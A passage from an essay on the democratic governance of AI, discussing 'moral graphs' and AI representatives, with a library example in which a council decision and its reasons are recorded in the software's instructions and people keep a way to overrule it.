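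A moral graph could inform the decision if the library asked residents and not just cardholders. Edelman and colleagues also imagine AI representatives that use such graphs to respond on the public's behalf faster than people can vote. They criticise existing proposals for such representatives because agents that extrapolate from past preferences aren't accountable, and they want theirs to give reasons that people can audit. But even if the software predicted residents' answers very well, residents would not have made the decision themselves. They can vote out a councillor, and they would need some comparable way to overrule the software.

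Suppose the council decides that the man may stay unless he shouts, and that staff must offer him help before they ask him to leave. The library can add this decision to the software's instructions, with the date, the council's reasons and the objections it heard. Staff who meet a case the council didn't foresee can take it to the council instead of quietly changing the instructions.
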